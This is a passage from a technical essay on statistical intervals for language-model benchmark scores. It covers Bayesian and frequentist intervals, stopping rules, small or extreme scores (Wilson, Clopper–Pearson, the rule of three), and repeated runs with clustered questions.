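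Evaluators can also show how much the posterior depends on the choice of prior. They can publish the raw count, 70 of 100, so that readers can apply their own priors, and give the posterior under several priors, as in the table above. To defend a specific claim, they can report how strong the prior has to be to support it. For example, if the claim is that the accuracy has less than a 5% probability of being above 75%, a prior centered on 60% supports it only if that prior is equivalent to about 22 or more questions. Readers can then ask whether the earlier evidence justifies a prior that strong, which is easier to argue about than the two parameters of a beta distribution.

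### Why the two intervals agree on large benchmarks

The prior matters less as the test gets longer. A prior worth 50 questions makes up a third of the total evidence after a 100-question test, but only 0.5% after a 10,000-question test. If a model scores 70% on 1,000 questions, the confidence interval is 67.2% to 72.8%. The credible interval is 67.1% to 72.8% with a uniform prior, and 66.7% to 72.3% with a prior worth 50 questions at 60% accuracy. With the same score on 10,000 questions, all three intervals agree to within a tenth of a percentage point.

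The Bernstein–von Mises theorem is the general result behind this. As data accumulate, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centered on the usual estimate, with a standard deviation equal to the usual standard error. For a benchmark, the usual estimate is the score, so the Bayesian and confidence intervals are nearly the same, although only the Bayesian interval can be read as having a 95% (or other chosen) probability of containing the true score.

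The theorem requires the prior to give some probability to accuracies near the true one, since no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. It also requires that the true accuracy not be at the edge of the possible range. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (Cousins, 2018), written for particle physicists, gives a similar warning about intervals that use only the likelihood. These intervals approach confidence intervals in large samples, but they need careful checking when the best estimate is on or close to a boundary, as it is when a model gets every question right.

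Statisticians can also choose a matching prior, one whose credible intervals come close to their stated coverage. For right-or-wrong questions, the usual candidate is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½). It is derived from the likelihood by a formula that gives equivalent results whether one works with p, p² or some other scale. For a score of 70 out of 100, its 95% credible interval is about 61% to 78%.

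The two intervals differ noticeably when the benchmark is small, the score is extreme or the prior is strong. Picking a result out of many makes both misleading. In the earlier example of 20 equally good models, the winner's credible interval under a uniform prior misses its true accuracy about as often as its confidence interval does. A prior that puts the models' accuracies close together would pull the winning score towards the others, and hierarchical models can learn such a prior from the scores themselves. Agreement between the two intervals doesn't show that either is right. Both usually assume independent questions, and if that is false, they agree more closely as the benchmark grows but still have the wrong width.

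### One success on the tenth attempt

The two approaches also disagree about whether the evaluator's plans matter. Suppose an agent fails a difficult hacking task nine times and succeeds on the tenth run. Let p now stand for its success probability on this task. The evaluator may have planned ten runs from the start or planned to keep going until the first success.

The upper end of an exact 95% confidence interval is the value of p at which a result this poor, or poorer, would have only a 2.5% chance. If the evaluator planned ten runs, the results that are at least this poor are no successes and one success, so the limit solves

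(1−p)^10 + 10p(1−p)^9 = 0.025,

which gives about 44.5%. If the plan was to stop at the first success, "at least this poor" means needing ten runs or more, which happens whenever the first nine fail. The limit then solves

(1−p)^9 = 0.025,

which gives about 33.6%. The lower limit is about 0.25% under both plans. So the same ten runs, with the same log files, rule out a success probability of 40% under one plan and not under the other.

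The posterior is the same whether the evaluator planned ten runs or planned to stop at the first success. The likelihood is 10p(1−p)^9 under the first plan, because the success could have come on any of the ten runs, and p(1−p)^9 under the second. The factor of 10 doesn't depend on p, so it cancels when the evaluator normalizes the posterior. With a uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(2, 10) under either plan, with a mean of 16.7% and a 95% credible interval from about 2% to 41%.

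Many Bayesians think this is correct, because the agent did the same things in the same order whatever the evaluator privately intended. According to the likelihood principle, two experiments with proportional likelihoods should lead to the same conclusions. Confidence intervals violate this principle because they depend on the probabilities of results that never happened. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) traces the more specific idea that the stopping rule shouldn't affect the conclusions to George Barnard in the 1940s. Cousins, who gives a version of the example with 10 successes in 100 trials, finds that when standard methods give absurd answers, the cause is often a bad violation of the likelihood principle. However, he also thinks the principle may be too restrictive in practice.

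The objection is that an evaluator who can choose when to stop can influence the result. Suppose a model's accuracy is exactly 50%, and an evaluator checks the posterior after every question and stops as soon as the 95% credible interval excludes 50%. Chance will eventually produce such an interval, though perhaps only after a very large number of questions. A patient evaluator could therefore publish a misleading result every time, and nothing in the Bayesian calculation would reveal the problem.

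A Bayesian can reply that the posterior's guarantee holds on average over the prior, not for each fixed accuracy. If the accuracies of the models that evaluators test are spread the way the prior says, 95% credible intervals will contain the true value 95% of the time under any stopping rule. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) repeats a simulation in which the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder demonstrated this kind of guarantee. The simulation generated 20,000 datasets with a true mean of zero and 20,000 with a true mean drawn from the prior. Among datasets with posterior odds of 3.5 to 1 for one hypothesis, about 3.5 times as many came from that hypothesis as from the other. Rouder had found that this still held when he kept collecting data until the odds reached 10 to 1 or he had 25 observations.

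But de Heide and Grünwald point out that the guarantee is an average over the prior, so it is only as good as the prior. Only someone who believes their prior enough to bet on it can fully ignore the stopping rule, and most published analyses use default priors that nobody would bet on. When de Heide and Grünwald fixed the true value instead of drawing it from the prior, the odds were no longer accurate for most default priors.

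With some default priors, the posterior still depends on the evaluator's plan for collecting data. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) notes that conclusions based on "objective" priors can differ depending on how the researchers collected the data. The Jeffreys prior is one such prior, because its formula uses the results that could have occurred. For the agent that succeeded on its tenth run, it gives an upper limit of about 38% if the evaluator planned ten runs and about 32% if the evaluator planned to run the agent until it succeeded.

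Even a committed Bayesian can have a practical reason to care about stopping rules. *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions* (2017) defends the Bayesian position in general, but argues that stopping rules matter when a decision-maker's policy can influence which rule other people choose. If a regulator accepts any posterior below some limit, regardless of the stopping rule, developers have a reason to stop testing when their results look best. The regulator would then want to know the rule or set it.

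It seems right that the plan shouldn't change what ten runs show about the agent, and that a paper should still report the plan. This takes one sentence, and readers need the plan to calculate a correct confidence interval from the published result.

### Proposals to publish posteriors for language models

Several groups have proposed reporting posteriors for language models. The simplest version gives each question its own beta distribution, based on repeated runs. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), for example, uses a uniform prior for each question and computes the probability that the last model in a series is more likely than the first to answer that question correctly. If the first model is right in one of five runs and the last in four of five, that probability is 96%.

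Hariri and colleagues do the same for whole benchmarks. They average the posteriors of the separate questions to estimate benchmark accuracy, and report the mean and a credible interval. They tested the method on four sets of competition mathematics problems, running the models 80 times on each problem, and compared it with Pass@k, a common measure of how likely a model is to succeed at least once in k attempts. They counted how many runs it took for the ranking of 11 models to settle into the one based on all 80 runs. On problems from HMMT, a student competition organized by Harvard and MIT, their method needed about 44 runs on average, compared with about 70 for the best Pass@k measure. On problems from a Brown University competition, it needed about 27, compared with about 49.

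The paper proves that, with a uniform prior, the method always ranks models in the same order as their plain average scores, so the gain in speed doesn't come from Bayesian statistics. The Bayesian part adds an estimate of uncertainty. When neighboring models that couldn't be separated with 95% confidence were given the same rank, 20 models on the 2025 AIME problems fell into only 11 ranks, even after 80 runs per problem. In a simulation of two models with true accuracies of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions, the better model came out ahead 84% of the time after 80 runs per question and 95% of the time after about 200.

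Putting a separate uniform prior on each question pulls a model's estimated accuracy towards 50%, and the pull is strong when there are few runs. By the paper's formula, a model that gets 70 of 100 questions right, with one run each, has an estimated accuracy of 1/3 + 70%/3, or about 57%, with a 95% credible interval of roughly 52% to 61%. The estimate is this low because one right answer moves a question's estimate only from 1/2 to 2/3, and one wrong answer moves it only to 1/3. Although each prior is uniform, 100 independent ones together imply, before any testing, that the average is almost certainly between 44% and 56%. The pull doesn't affect rankings, since it follows the same rule for every model, and with 80 runs per question the estimate rises to 69.5%, but the one-run figure is not suitable to publish as the model's accuracy.

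With a separate posterior for each question, one can also estimate things that an average doesn't show, such as how many questions a model would get right more than 90% of the time. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*. On 27 questions from GAIA, which tests AI assistants on tasks such as searching the web, a single run of GPT-5.4 nano passed 17, or 63%. With repeated runs, the posterior for the average centered on 54%, and the most likely number of questions with a success probability above 90% was only 6. Part of the gap between 63% and 54% may come from the settings, because the single run always took the most likely token while the repeated runs sampled at random. Even so, the estimate of 6 is a useful caution against taking a single pass as a sign that the model can do the task reliably.

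Kher and colleagues also use the fact that a Bayesian posterior does not depend on the rule for when to stop collecting data. After every run, their program picks the question on which another run should reduce the uncertainty most. This would invalidate confidence intervals that assume a fixed number of runs, but the posterior needs no adjustment. On GAIA and on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, this method took 43% to 44% fewer runs than going through the questions in turn.

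They are unusually open about the effect of the prior. They reran their estimates under five priors, from the uniform to Beta(0.1, 0.1), which puts most of its weight on a model almost always or almost never behaving in a given way. On JailbreakBench, they estimated how many of 100 harmful requests a model would refuse more than 95% of the time. With an average of five runs per request, the typical error was at least 60 requests larger under the worst prior than under the best. Five runs are too few to tell whether a model refuses a request more than 95% of the time, so the estimate depends heavily on the prior. If the model refuses all five times, the uniform prior gives a 26% probability that its refusal rate is above 95%, and Beta(0.1, 0.1) gives 89%.

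Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, a paper from Tencent, take their background information from other models. They ran six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1, ten times on each of 50 questions to learn how hard each question was for models of different strength. They then gave the questions to five other models and calculated the probability that each belonged between any two neighbors in the OpenAI series. The result is a statement like "DeepSeek-R1 is probably between o3-mini-high and o1". This method can separate models that have the same score, since a right answer counts for more on a question that only o1 can handle than on one that GPT-4 also gets right.

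With 20 questions, the most likely position still had a probability of at least 65% for every model, but with ten or fewer it fell below 50%. Those probabilities assume that all models lie on one scale of ability and that the questions are independent of each other once a model's place on the scale is known. A model that is strong in mathematics and weak in chemistry doesn't fit those assumptions, so a 65% probability that it lies between two others may reflect the assumed scale more than the model's abilities.

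## Which interval is reliable for a small benchmark or an extreme score?

The usual formula, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works well for a score of 70 out of 100 but is one of the worst choices for a 20-question test or a score near 0% or 100%.

Small tests are increasingly common because hard questions are expensive to write and check. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) give several examples in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. An AIME exam has 15 problems, MLE-bench has 75 Kaggle data science competitions, and FrontierMath has about 300 advanced mathematics problems in 23 categories, some of which contain fewer than three. Large benchmarks also become small when researchers report a separate score for each category.

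### Twenty out of twenty

Suppose a model answers all 20 questions on a test correctly. The standard error is √(1 × 0 / 20) = 0, so the usual 95% interval runs from 100% to 100%. This interval is too narrow, because a model with a true accuracy of 95% would get a perfect score on such a test 36% of the time.

With 19 right answers out of 20, the usual 95% interval runs from 85.4% to 104.6%, which is obviously wrong because accuracy can't exceed 100%. A less obvious problem is that the interval misses the true accuracy too often. If the model's true accuracy is 95%, the interval contains it only when the model gets 16 to 19 questions right, which happens in about 64% of tests.

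The formula fails because it estimates the standard error from the observed score. The variance of a single answer, p(1 − p), shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. A lucky score near 100% therefore gives too small a standard error, and the interval is narrowest when the score is furthest above the true value.

Adding questions improves the usual interval's coverage, but not steadily. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated its exact coverage for many test sizes in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*. If the true success rate is 0.5%, as it might be for a model on very hard questions, the coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 questions and then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop occurs because the number of right answers has to be a whole number. When the model gets exactly one question right, which happens about 15% of the time at these test sizes, the upper end of the interval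 is about 2.96 divided by the number of questions. That is just above 0.5% with 591 questions and just below it with 592, where the interval misses the true rate.

Textbooks usually warn about this with a rule of thumb, such as requiring at least five expected right answers and five expected wrong ones. Brown and colleagues show that coverage under this rule can still be as low as 87.5%, however long the test is. Requiring ten of each raises that minimum only to 92.6%.

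### The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals

Edwin Wilson published a better method in 1927. The usual formula calculates one standard error, at the observed score, and uses it for every possible accuracy. Wilson's method goes through the possible accuracies one by one. For each p, it uses the standard error that a model with accuracy p would really have, and keeps p if the observed score is within 1.96 of those standard errors. For 20 out of 20, the accuracies that pass are those with

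(1 − p)² ≤ 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 20.

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) gives 1 − p ≤ 0.192p, so p is at least 1/1.192, or 83.9%. The Wilson interval is therefore 83.9% to 100%.

Solving the same inequality for any score s on n questions, with z = 1.96, gives

[ s + z²/(2n) ± z √( s(1 − s)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

The middle of this interval is close to the score the model would have had with two more right answers and two more wrong ones, not the model's actual score. In 1998, the statisticians Alan Agresti and Brent Coull turned this into a shortcut by adding the four imaginary answers and applying the usual formula. The shortcut is easy to remember, but the upper end of the resulting interval can still go past 100%.

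In 1934, Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published an exact method that doesn't use the normal distribution. It produced the earlier interval for the agent that succeeded once in ten planned runs. Each limit is the accuracy at which a score at least as extreme as the observed one would have a 2.5% chance. For 20 out of 20, the lower limit solves p²⁰ = 0.025, which gives 83.2%, and the upper limit is 100%.

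The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true accuracy at least 95% of the time, whatever that accuracy is, and often more, because it is wider than it needs to be. After 70 right answers out of 100, a uniform prior gives the posterior Beta(71, 31), and the credible interval takes both of its ends from that distribution. The Clopper–Pearson interval takes its lower end from Beta(70, 31), which has one fewer right answer, and its upper end from Beta(71, 30), which has one fewer wrong answer. These two changes move the ends apart and make the interval wider than the credible interval.

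| Result | Usual formula | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Credible interval, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | 61.0% to 79.0% | 60.4% to 78.1% | 60.0% to 78.8% | 60.4% to 78.1% |
| 14 of 20 | 49.9% to 90.1% | 48.1% to 85.5% | 45.7% to 88.1% | 47.8% to 85.4% |
| 19 of 20 | 85.4% to 104.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% | 75.1% to 99.9% | 76.2% to 98.8% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% | 83.2% to 100% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

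If a model's true accuracy is 95%, then on a 20-question benchmark the Wilson interval contains that accuracy about 92% of the time and the Clopper–Pearson interval about 98%, compared with 64% for the usual formula.

### A credible interval that leaves out 100%

The credible interval in the table's last entry stops at 99.9% (99.88% before rounding), even though the model made no mistakes and 100% is the accuracy that fits the result best. This is because the standard method cuts 2.5% of the probability from each end of the posterior. After a perfect score, the posterior is highest at 100%, so the upper cut removes the most plausible values.

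This can make the interval useless for very good models. If a model's true accuracy is 99.9%, the interval from a 20-question test never contains it, because even a perfect score gives an upper limit of 99.88%.

The simplest repair is to cut the whole 5% from the bottom, which gives 86.7% to 100% for 20 out of 20. Brown and colleagues recommend the interval based on the Jeffreys prior. They keep the 2.5% cut at the bottom and set the upper end to 100% whenever the score is perfect. Their interval for the same score is 88.3% to 100%.

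Its lower end is more than four points above the 83.9% from the uniform prior, although statisticians use both priors to bring in as little outside information as possible. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, which deals with the opposite case of an event that has never happened, warns that such priors can give conflicting advice. The paper recommends using whatever real information is available and looking at the whole posterior, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". That seems a good rule when an evaluator has solid evidence about the model. Otherwise, the evaluator can report the limits under both priors.

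### The rule of three

If a model answers all n questions correctly, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/n. A model with true error rate e has probability (1 − e)ⁿ of making no errors, and the limit comes from setting this to 5% and solving for e. The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. If the model answers every question wrong, the same limit applies to its success rate.

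This is the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, its origin is unknown, and it was first discussed in the medical literature in 1975. Doctors mostly associate it with a 1983 article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, call it "Hanley's simple formula" and recommend it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. They state it for samples of more than 30. With 30 questions, the rule gives a limit of 10%, and the exact limit is 9.5%. With 100 questions, the limits are 3% and 2.95%.

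Suppose an agent fails all 50 tasks on a test of hacking skills. The usual formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, but by the rule of three, the agent's true success rate on such tasks could be as high as 6%. To lower that limit to 1%, the agent would have to fail 300 tasks in a row.

The rule of three gives a tighter limit (3/n) than the Clopper–Pearson interval (about 3.7/n) because Clopper–Pearson splits its 5% error rate between the two ends of the interval, while the rule of three assigns all of it to one end. Either is reasonable if the evaluator says which one they used.

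### 80,000 simulated tests

Bowyer and colleagues used simulated models to measure the coverage of five kinds of interval: the usual one, a bootstrap interval, the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, and a Bayesian credible interval with a uniform prior. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly at random between 0% and 100%. For each accuracy, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). For each test, they calculated all five intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%. They repeated the whole experiment five times with different random numbers.

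The usual interval and the bootstrap fell short of their stated coverage. Even with 100 questions, the usual "95%" interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage at all four sizes. Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

Much of the failure comes from scores of 0% and 100%, where the usual interval is a single point that misses the true accuracy. If all true accuracies are equally likely, so are all possible numbers of right answers. Half of all three-question tests then end in a score of 0% or 100%, so the interval's coverage can't be above 50%. With 100 questions, only 2 tests in 101 end that way, but they account for most of the gap between the actual coverage of 92.5% and the intended 95%. The bootstrap has the same weakness, because resampling 20 right answers always gives 20 right answers.

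The same thing happens with real results. The paper calculates intervals for a 20-question benchmark from LangChain, in which an agent has 26 tools, one for each letter, and must call them in the right order to type out given strings. For some models, the usual interval collapses to a single point, and for others it extends below 0% or above 100%. Both problems also occur on a 2025 AIME exam, which has 15 questions.

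The main experiment is a weak test of the Bayesian interval because it drew the true accuracies from the uniform distribution, which is also the prior that the Bayesian method assumes. A 95% credible interval always has 95% coverage on average over its own prior, so only random noise could have moved the measured coverage away from 95%. The Wilson interval's good result is more informative because the design didn't guarantee it.

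The paper checks this in three further experiments, where the true accuracies clustered around 50%, 83% or 17% while the Bayesian method kept its uniform prior. Its intervals were too wide on small tests, but the problem shrank quickly as the tests got longer. With three questions, for example, even a perfect score gives a credible interval from about 40% to 99%, so the interval always contains a true accuracy of 50%. The results were much the same in another check, which fixed the true accuracy at 50%, 80% or 95% and simulated 3,000 tests for each.

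These checks are reassuring for ordinary scores, and an interval that is too wide usually does less harm than one that is too narrow. But none of the checks sets the accuracy above 95%, where the credible interval can mislead because it leaves out the highest accuracies.

Bowyer and colleagues also ran simulations for comparisons between two models, tests with related questions, and the F1 score, which combines a classifier's false alarms and misses. Their Bayesian methods again came closest to the stated coverage, and they recommend using them especially where no simple non-Bayesian method exists.

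### Newer simulations

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested more methods in harsher conditions to choose the default settings for the Python package evalstats. For right-or-wrong questions, Arawjo simulated models with 12 fixed accuracies from 2% to 98%, running 2,000 tests of at most 100 questions for each combination of accuracy and test size. Fixing the accuracies lets Arawjo report the worst case as well as the average.

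| Method | Average coverage | Worst coverage | Average width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18.2 |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 18.3 |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 |
| Jeffreys prior | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20.2 |
| Bayesian, assuming independent questions | 94.9% | 81.0% | 20.9 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 |

A model with 98% accuracy taking a ten-question test illustrates the worst cases. It gets a perfect score 82% of the time, and the usual interval then excludes its true accuracy, so the interval's coverage is about 18%. A credible interval with a uniform prior contains 98% after a perfect score, but a single mistake lowers its upper end to 97.7%, so its coverage is about 82%.

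Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval. The Jeffreys interval scored slightly better on a combined measure of width and coverage, but he preferred non-Bayesian methods for the package where possible. He also strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 questions.

The usual formula did better in tests on real benchmark results than in the simulations. These tests drew small samples from each benchmark and treated the full benchmark's average as the truth. The usual formula's coverage was 84.9% with 15 questions and 94.9% with 100, while the Wilson interval's stayed at about 96%. The simulations include many accuracies near 0% and 100%, so they understate how well the usual formula works on a typical 100-question benchmark.

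Arawjo disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues about how to compare two models that answer the same questions. He found that their Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 questions, and he prefers an interval by the statisticians Douglas Bonett and Robert Price that is quicker to compute. The Bonett-Price interval's worst coverage was 91.7%, against 89.0% for the Bayesian method.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found the same weakness in the usual formula. In its simulations, the Wilson interval's coverage fell to a low of 89%, with 11 questions and an accuracy of 95%. The paper prefers Agresti and Coull's shortcut, whose coverage never fell below 92.5%, but considers every method except the usual one reasonable.

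### Which method to use

The Wilson interval is a good default for benchmarks of any size whose questions are scored right or wrong. Several recent AI papers use it. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) does so because its groups of tasks are small and many of its rates are close to zero. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors in text written by language models, gives the example of a 100% rate on 180 prompts, which has a Wilson interval of 97.9% to 100%.

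With fewer than about 15 questions, the main problem is the lack of data. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), which studies agents that operate a computer, recommends the Wilson interval for as few as three runs. The interval's coverage remains reliable, but three successes in three runs give a range as wide as 44% to 100%. The evalstats package reports no statistics below 15 questions. Publishing the raw count is more useful than reporting nothing, with an interval to discourage readers from overinterpreting it.

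The Wilson and Jeffreys intervals are about equally good for benchmarks of 15 to a few hundred questions, if the Jeffreys interval's lower end is moved to 0% or its upper end to 100% for extreme scores. Brown and colleagues recommended either interval for up to 40 questions and Agresti and Coull's shortcut beyond that, mainly because the shortcut was simple. Simplicity matters less now that standard software calculates all three.

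With thousands of questions, the usual formula is fine for scores in the middle of the range. For extreme scores, the number of mistakes (or successes) matters more than the number of questions. If a model gets 998 of 1,000 questions right, the upper limit on its error rate is 0.48% with the usual interval and 0.73% with the Wilson interval. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately gave no exact number of questions above which the usual formula is safe, because that number depends on the case.

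The Clopper–Pearson interval is the better choice when someone has to rely on the 95%, for example when a developer claims that a model is below a threshold, because it guarantees at least 95% coverage. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative", but for 70 out of 100 it is only about one percentage point wider than the Wilson interval, which seems acceptable.

None of these methods corrects for related questions. In one set of experiments, *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) found that intervals that accounted for related trials were typically about four times as wide as Wilson intervals.

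The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson formulas also don't apply to questions with partial credit. For averages of such marks, Arawjo recommends converting the average to a logarithmic scale with no upper or lower limit, calculating the interval on that scale and converting it back. In his simulations with marks between 0 and 1, this method's coverage never fell below 90.4%, while the ordinary interval's coverage fell as low as 37.6%.

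## How do related questions and repeated runs change the interval?

The intervals so far assume that the model ran once on each question and that the questions were unrelated. Often neither is true. An evaluator may run an agent ten times on each task, or a reading test may ask 16 questions about one passage. The results then contain less evidence than the same number of results from unrelated questions, each run once.

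### Differences between questions and differences between runs

Suppose a benchmark has m questions and the evaluator runs the model K times on each. Two variances measure the two kinds of chance in the score. B is the variance of the model's success probabilities between questions. For a question with success probability pᵢ, the variance between runs is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and W is the average of this variance over the questions.

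For questions marked right or wrong, B + W = p(1 − p), which is the variance in the usual formula. Extra runs average out W but do nothing about B, so

standard error for generalized accuracy = √( (B + W/K) / m ).

For benchmark accuracy the questions are fixed, and B drops out:

standard error for benchmark accuracy = √( W / (mK) ).

This time the steady and erratic models each answer 50 questions 10 times and get 250 of the 500 answers right, so both score 50%.

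The steady model solves 25 questions on every run and never solves the other 25. Its success probabilities are all 0 or 1, so W is zero and B is 0.25. The standard error for benchmark accuracy is zero, because another ten runs would give the same results. For generalized accuracy it is √(0.25/50), or about 7.1 points, the same as with one run per question instead of ten.

The erratic model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, so B is zero and W is 0.25. Both standard errors are √(0.25/500), or about 2.2 points. Because all questions are equally hard for this model, rerunning an old question is as informative as running a new one.

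Putting n = 500, the total number of results, into the usual formula gives 2.2 points for both models. This is correct for the erratic model. For the steady model, it is too small by a factor of about three for generalized accuracy and too large for benchmark accuracy, where the correct value is zero.

Real models fall between these extremes, so an interval that treats all mK runs as independent is always too narrow for generalized accuracy and too wide for benchmark accuracy. This pooled interval uses a variance of (B + W)/(mK), but the correct variance is (KB + W)/(mK) for generalized accuracy and W/(mK) for benchmark accuracy. The pooled interval is right for either one only if all questions are equally hard for the model.

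### How wrong the pooled interval is in practice

Ye mentions in his introduction that the pooled interval is about twice too wide for the fixed set of problems and about twice too narrow for new ones. The measurement comes from Zhou and colleagues, whose five runs on each LeetCode problem allowed a direct comparison. For the 14 models whose settings were consistent, the pooled interval from 495 runs was too narrow for generalized accuracy by a median factor of 2.05 and too wide for benchmark accuracy by a median factor of 1.96. Three of the models show the range:

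| Model | Score | Width for benchmark accuracy | Width when pooling 495 runs | Width for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 4.1 points | 8.6 points | 18.2 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 4.4 points | 6.9 points | 13.3 points |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 1.9 points | 8.4 points | 18.6 points |

These are full widths of 95% intervals. Qwen-Turbo is close to the steady model. On about 95% of the problems, it either passes all five runs or fails all five, so the pooled interval for its benchmark accuracy is more than four times too wide.

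For generalized accuracy, pooled intervals are too narrow by a factor of √(1 + (K − 1)ρ), where K is the number of runs per question and ρ = B/(B + W) is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variance that lies between questions. The median ρ was 0.744, which for five runs gives a factor of √3.98, or 1.99, close to the measured 2.05. In simulations based on three of the models, the pooled "95%" interval contained the generalized accuracy only 60% to 72% of the time, but it almost always contained the benchmark accuracy.

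With correct intervals for generalized accuracy, Zhou and colleagues could not separate 12 of the leaderboard's 15 pairs of neighboring models at the 95% level, including those among the top three. Pooled intervals would have made many of these differences look real.

To get the standard error for generalized accuracy, the evaluator averages the K runs of each question, takes the standard deviation of the m averages and divides it by √m. For benchmark accuracy, the evaluator needs W and estimates it by averaging K/(K − 1) × s(1 − s) over all questions, where s is the share of a question's K runs that the model passed. A question passed in four of five runs contributes 5/4 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.2 to that average.

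### What more runs can buy

Running each question more times can't reduce the variance for generalized accuracy below B/m. How much the extra runs help depends on the ratio of W to B. Miller gives a hypothetical case where success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Compared with a single run, two runs of each question cut the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half. Unlimited runs would cut it by two thirds, making the interval 42% narrower.

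Repeated runs would help much less for the models that Zhou and colleagues tested. These models either always or never solved most problems, so even unlimited runs would narrow the median model's interval by at most 14%, and the most variable model's by 23%. These figures come from one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3, which is lower than many evaluators use. Repeated runs would help more if the answers were more random or more of the questions were of medium difficulty.

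Whether to buy runs or questions then depends on the prices. With a fixed budget, the best number of runs per question is

K = √( (W/B) × (cost of a new question / cost of a run) ).

If new questions are free, the evaluator should run each one once and use the whole budget to cover more questions. On the LeetCode problems, W/B was about 0.28, so if writing and checking a new problem costs as much as 100 runs, about five runs per problem gives the narrowest interval. The exact number of runs matters little. If problems cost ten times what the evaluator assumed, staying with five runs makes the interval only 1.3% wider than the best number of runs would.

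A stronger reason for repeated runs is that a single pass can't separate B from W. An interval for benchmark accuracy from one pass therefore has to be wide enough for the erratic model, even if the model is the steady one. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) proves a version of this. For some sets of tasks, any single-pass interval with guaranteed coverage must have some width, even though every run of a task would end the same way and one run of each gives the benchmark accuracy exactly. The proven minimum is about 4 points for 50 tasks by the paper's large-sample formula, compared with 28 points for the usual interval at a score of 50%. Two or three runs per question are enough for a rough estimate of W.

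Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero as a way to eliminate W without repeated runs. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and its success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero it always picks the likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. W falls from 1/6 to zero, but B rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The variance of a single pass stays the same, and more runs no longer reduce it. Setting the temperature to zero can also change the expected score, which rises from 67% to 75% if the success probabilities are spread evenly between one third and 1.

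For a test of this type, Miller recommends scoring each question by the probability that the model gives to the correct token. This removes W without changing the model's behavior. It doesn't work when the model reasons at length before answering, as most current models do.

With repeated runs, an evaluator can also estimate how many questions a model solves reliably, as Kher and colleagues did with a Bayesian posterior. Ye's method needs no prior to estimate, for example, the share of questions that a model solves at least half the time. For each possible distribution of success probabilities across the benchmark, it works out how much the results would vary from run to run. It discards the distributions that fit the observed counts badly and reports the range of values that the rest allow. This interval has at least 95% coverage whatever the questions are like. Wilson's interval for a single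 accuracy is built the same way. The common shortcut is to count the questions with an observed pass rate above the cut-off and then bootstrap, which gave too little coverage in 41 of 135 simulated settings.

Ye applied the method to a small DeepSeek model and a version trained further with reinforcement learning, running each 128 times on 1,060 mathematics problems. The interval for the share of problems solved at least half the time was 57% to 65% for the original and 67% to 72% for the further trained version. The data give only a lower limit on the share of problems a model could ever solve, because a model that fails a problem 128 times may still have a small chance of solving it. These results are for the 1,060 problems only. Ye's intervals for a wider population of problems were about twice as wide as those of the best competing method.

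### Questions that come in groups

Repeated runs are the simplest case of related results. In some reading tests, each passage comes with several questions, so one error in interpreting the passage is likely to produce several wrong answers. Answers within such a group of questions, or *cluster*, are correlated, though less strongly than repeated runs of the same question.

The *clustered standard error*, a standard tool in the social sciences, allows for this. For every question, the evaluator calculates how far its mark is above or below the average. The usual formula squares these deviations one by one. The clustered version first adds up the deviations within each cluster, then squares the totals:

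clustered standard error = √( D₁² + D₂² + … ) / n,

where D₁ is the sum of the deviations in the first cluster and so on, and n is the number of questions. If the questions in a cluster are unrelated, their deviations mostly cancel and the result is about the same as before. If they rise and fall together, the totals are large.

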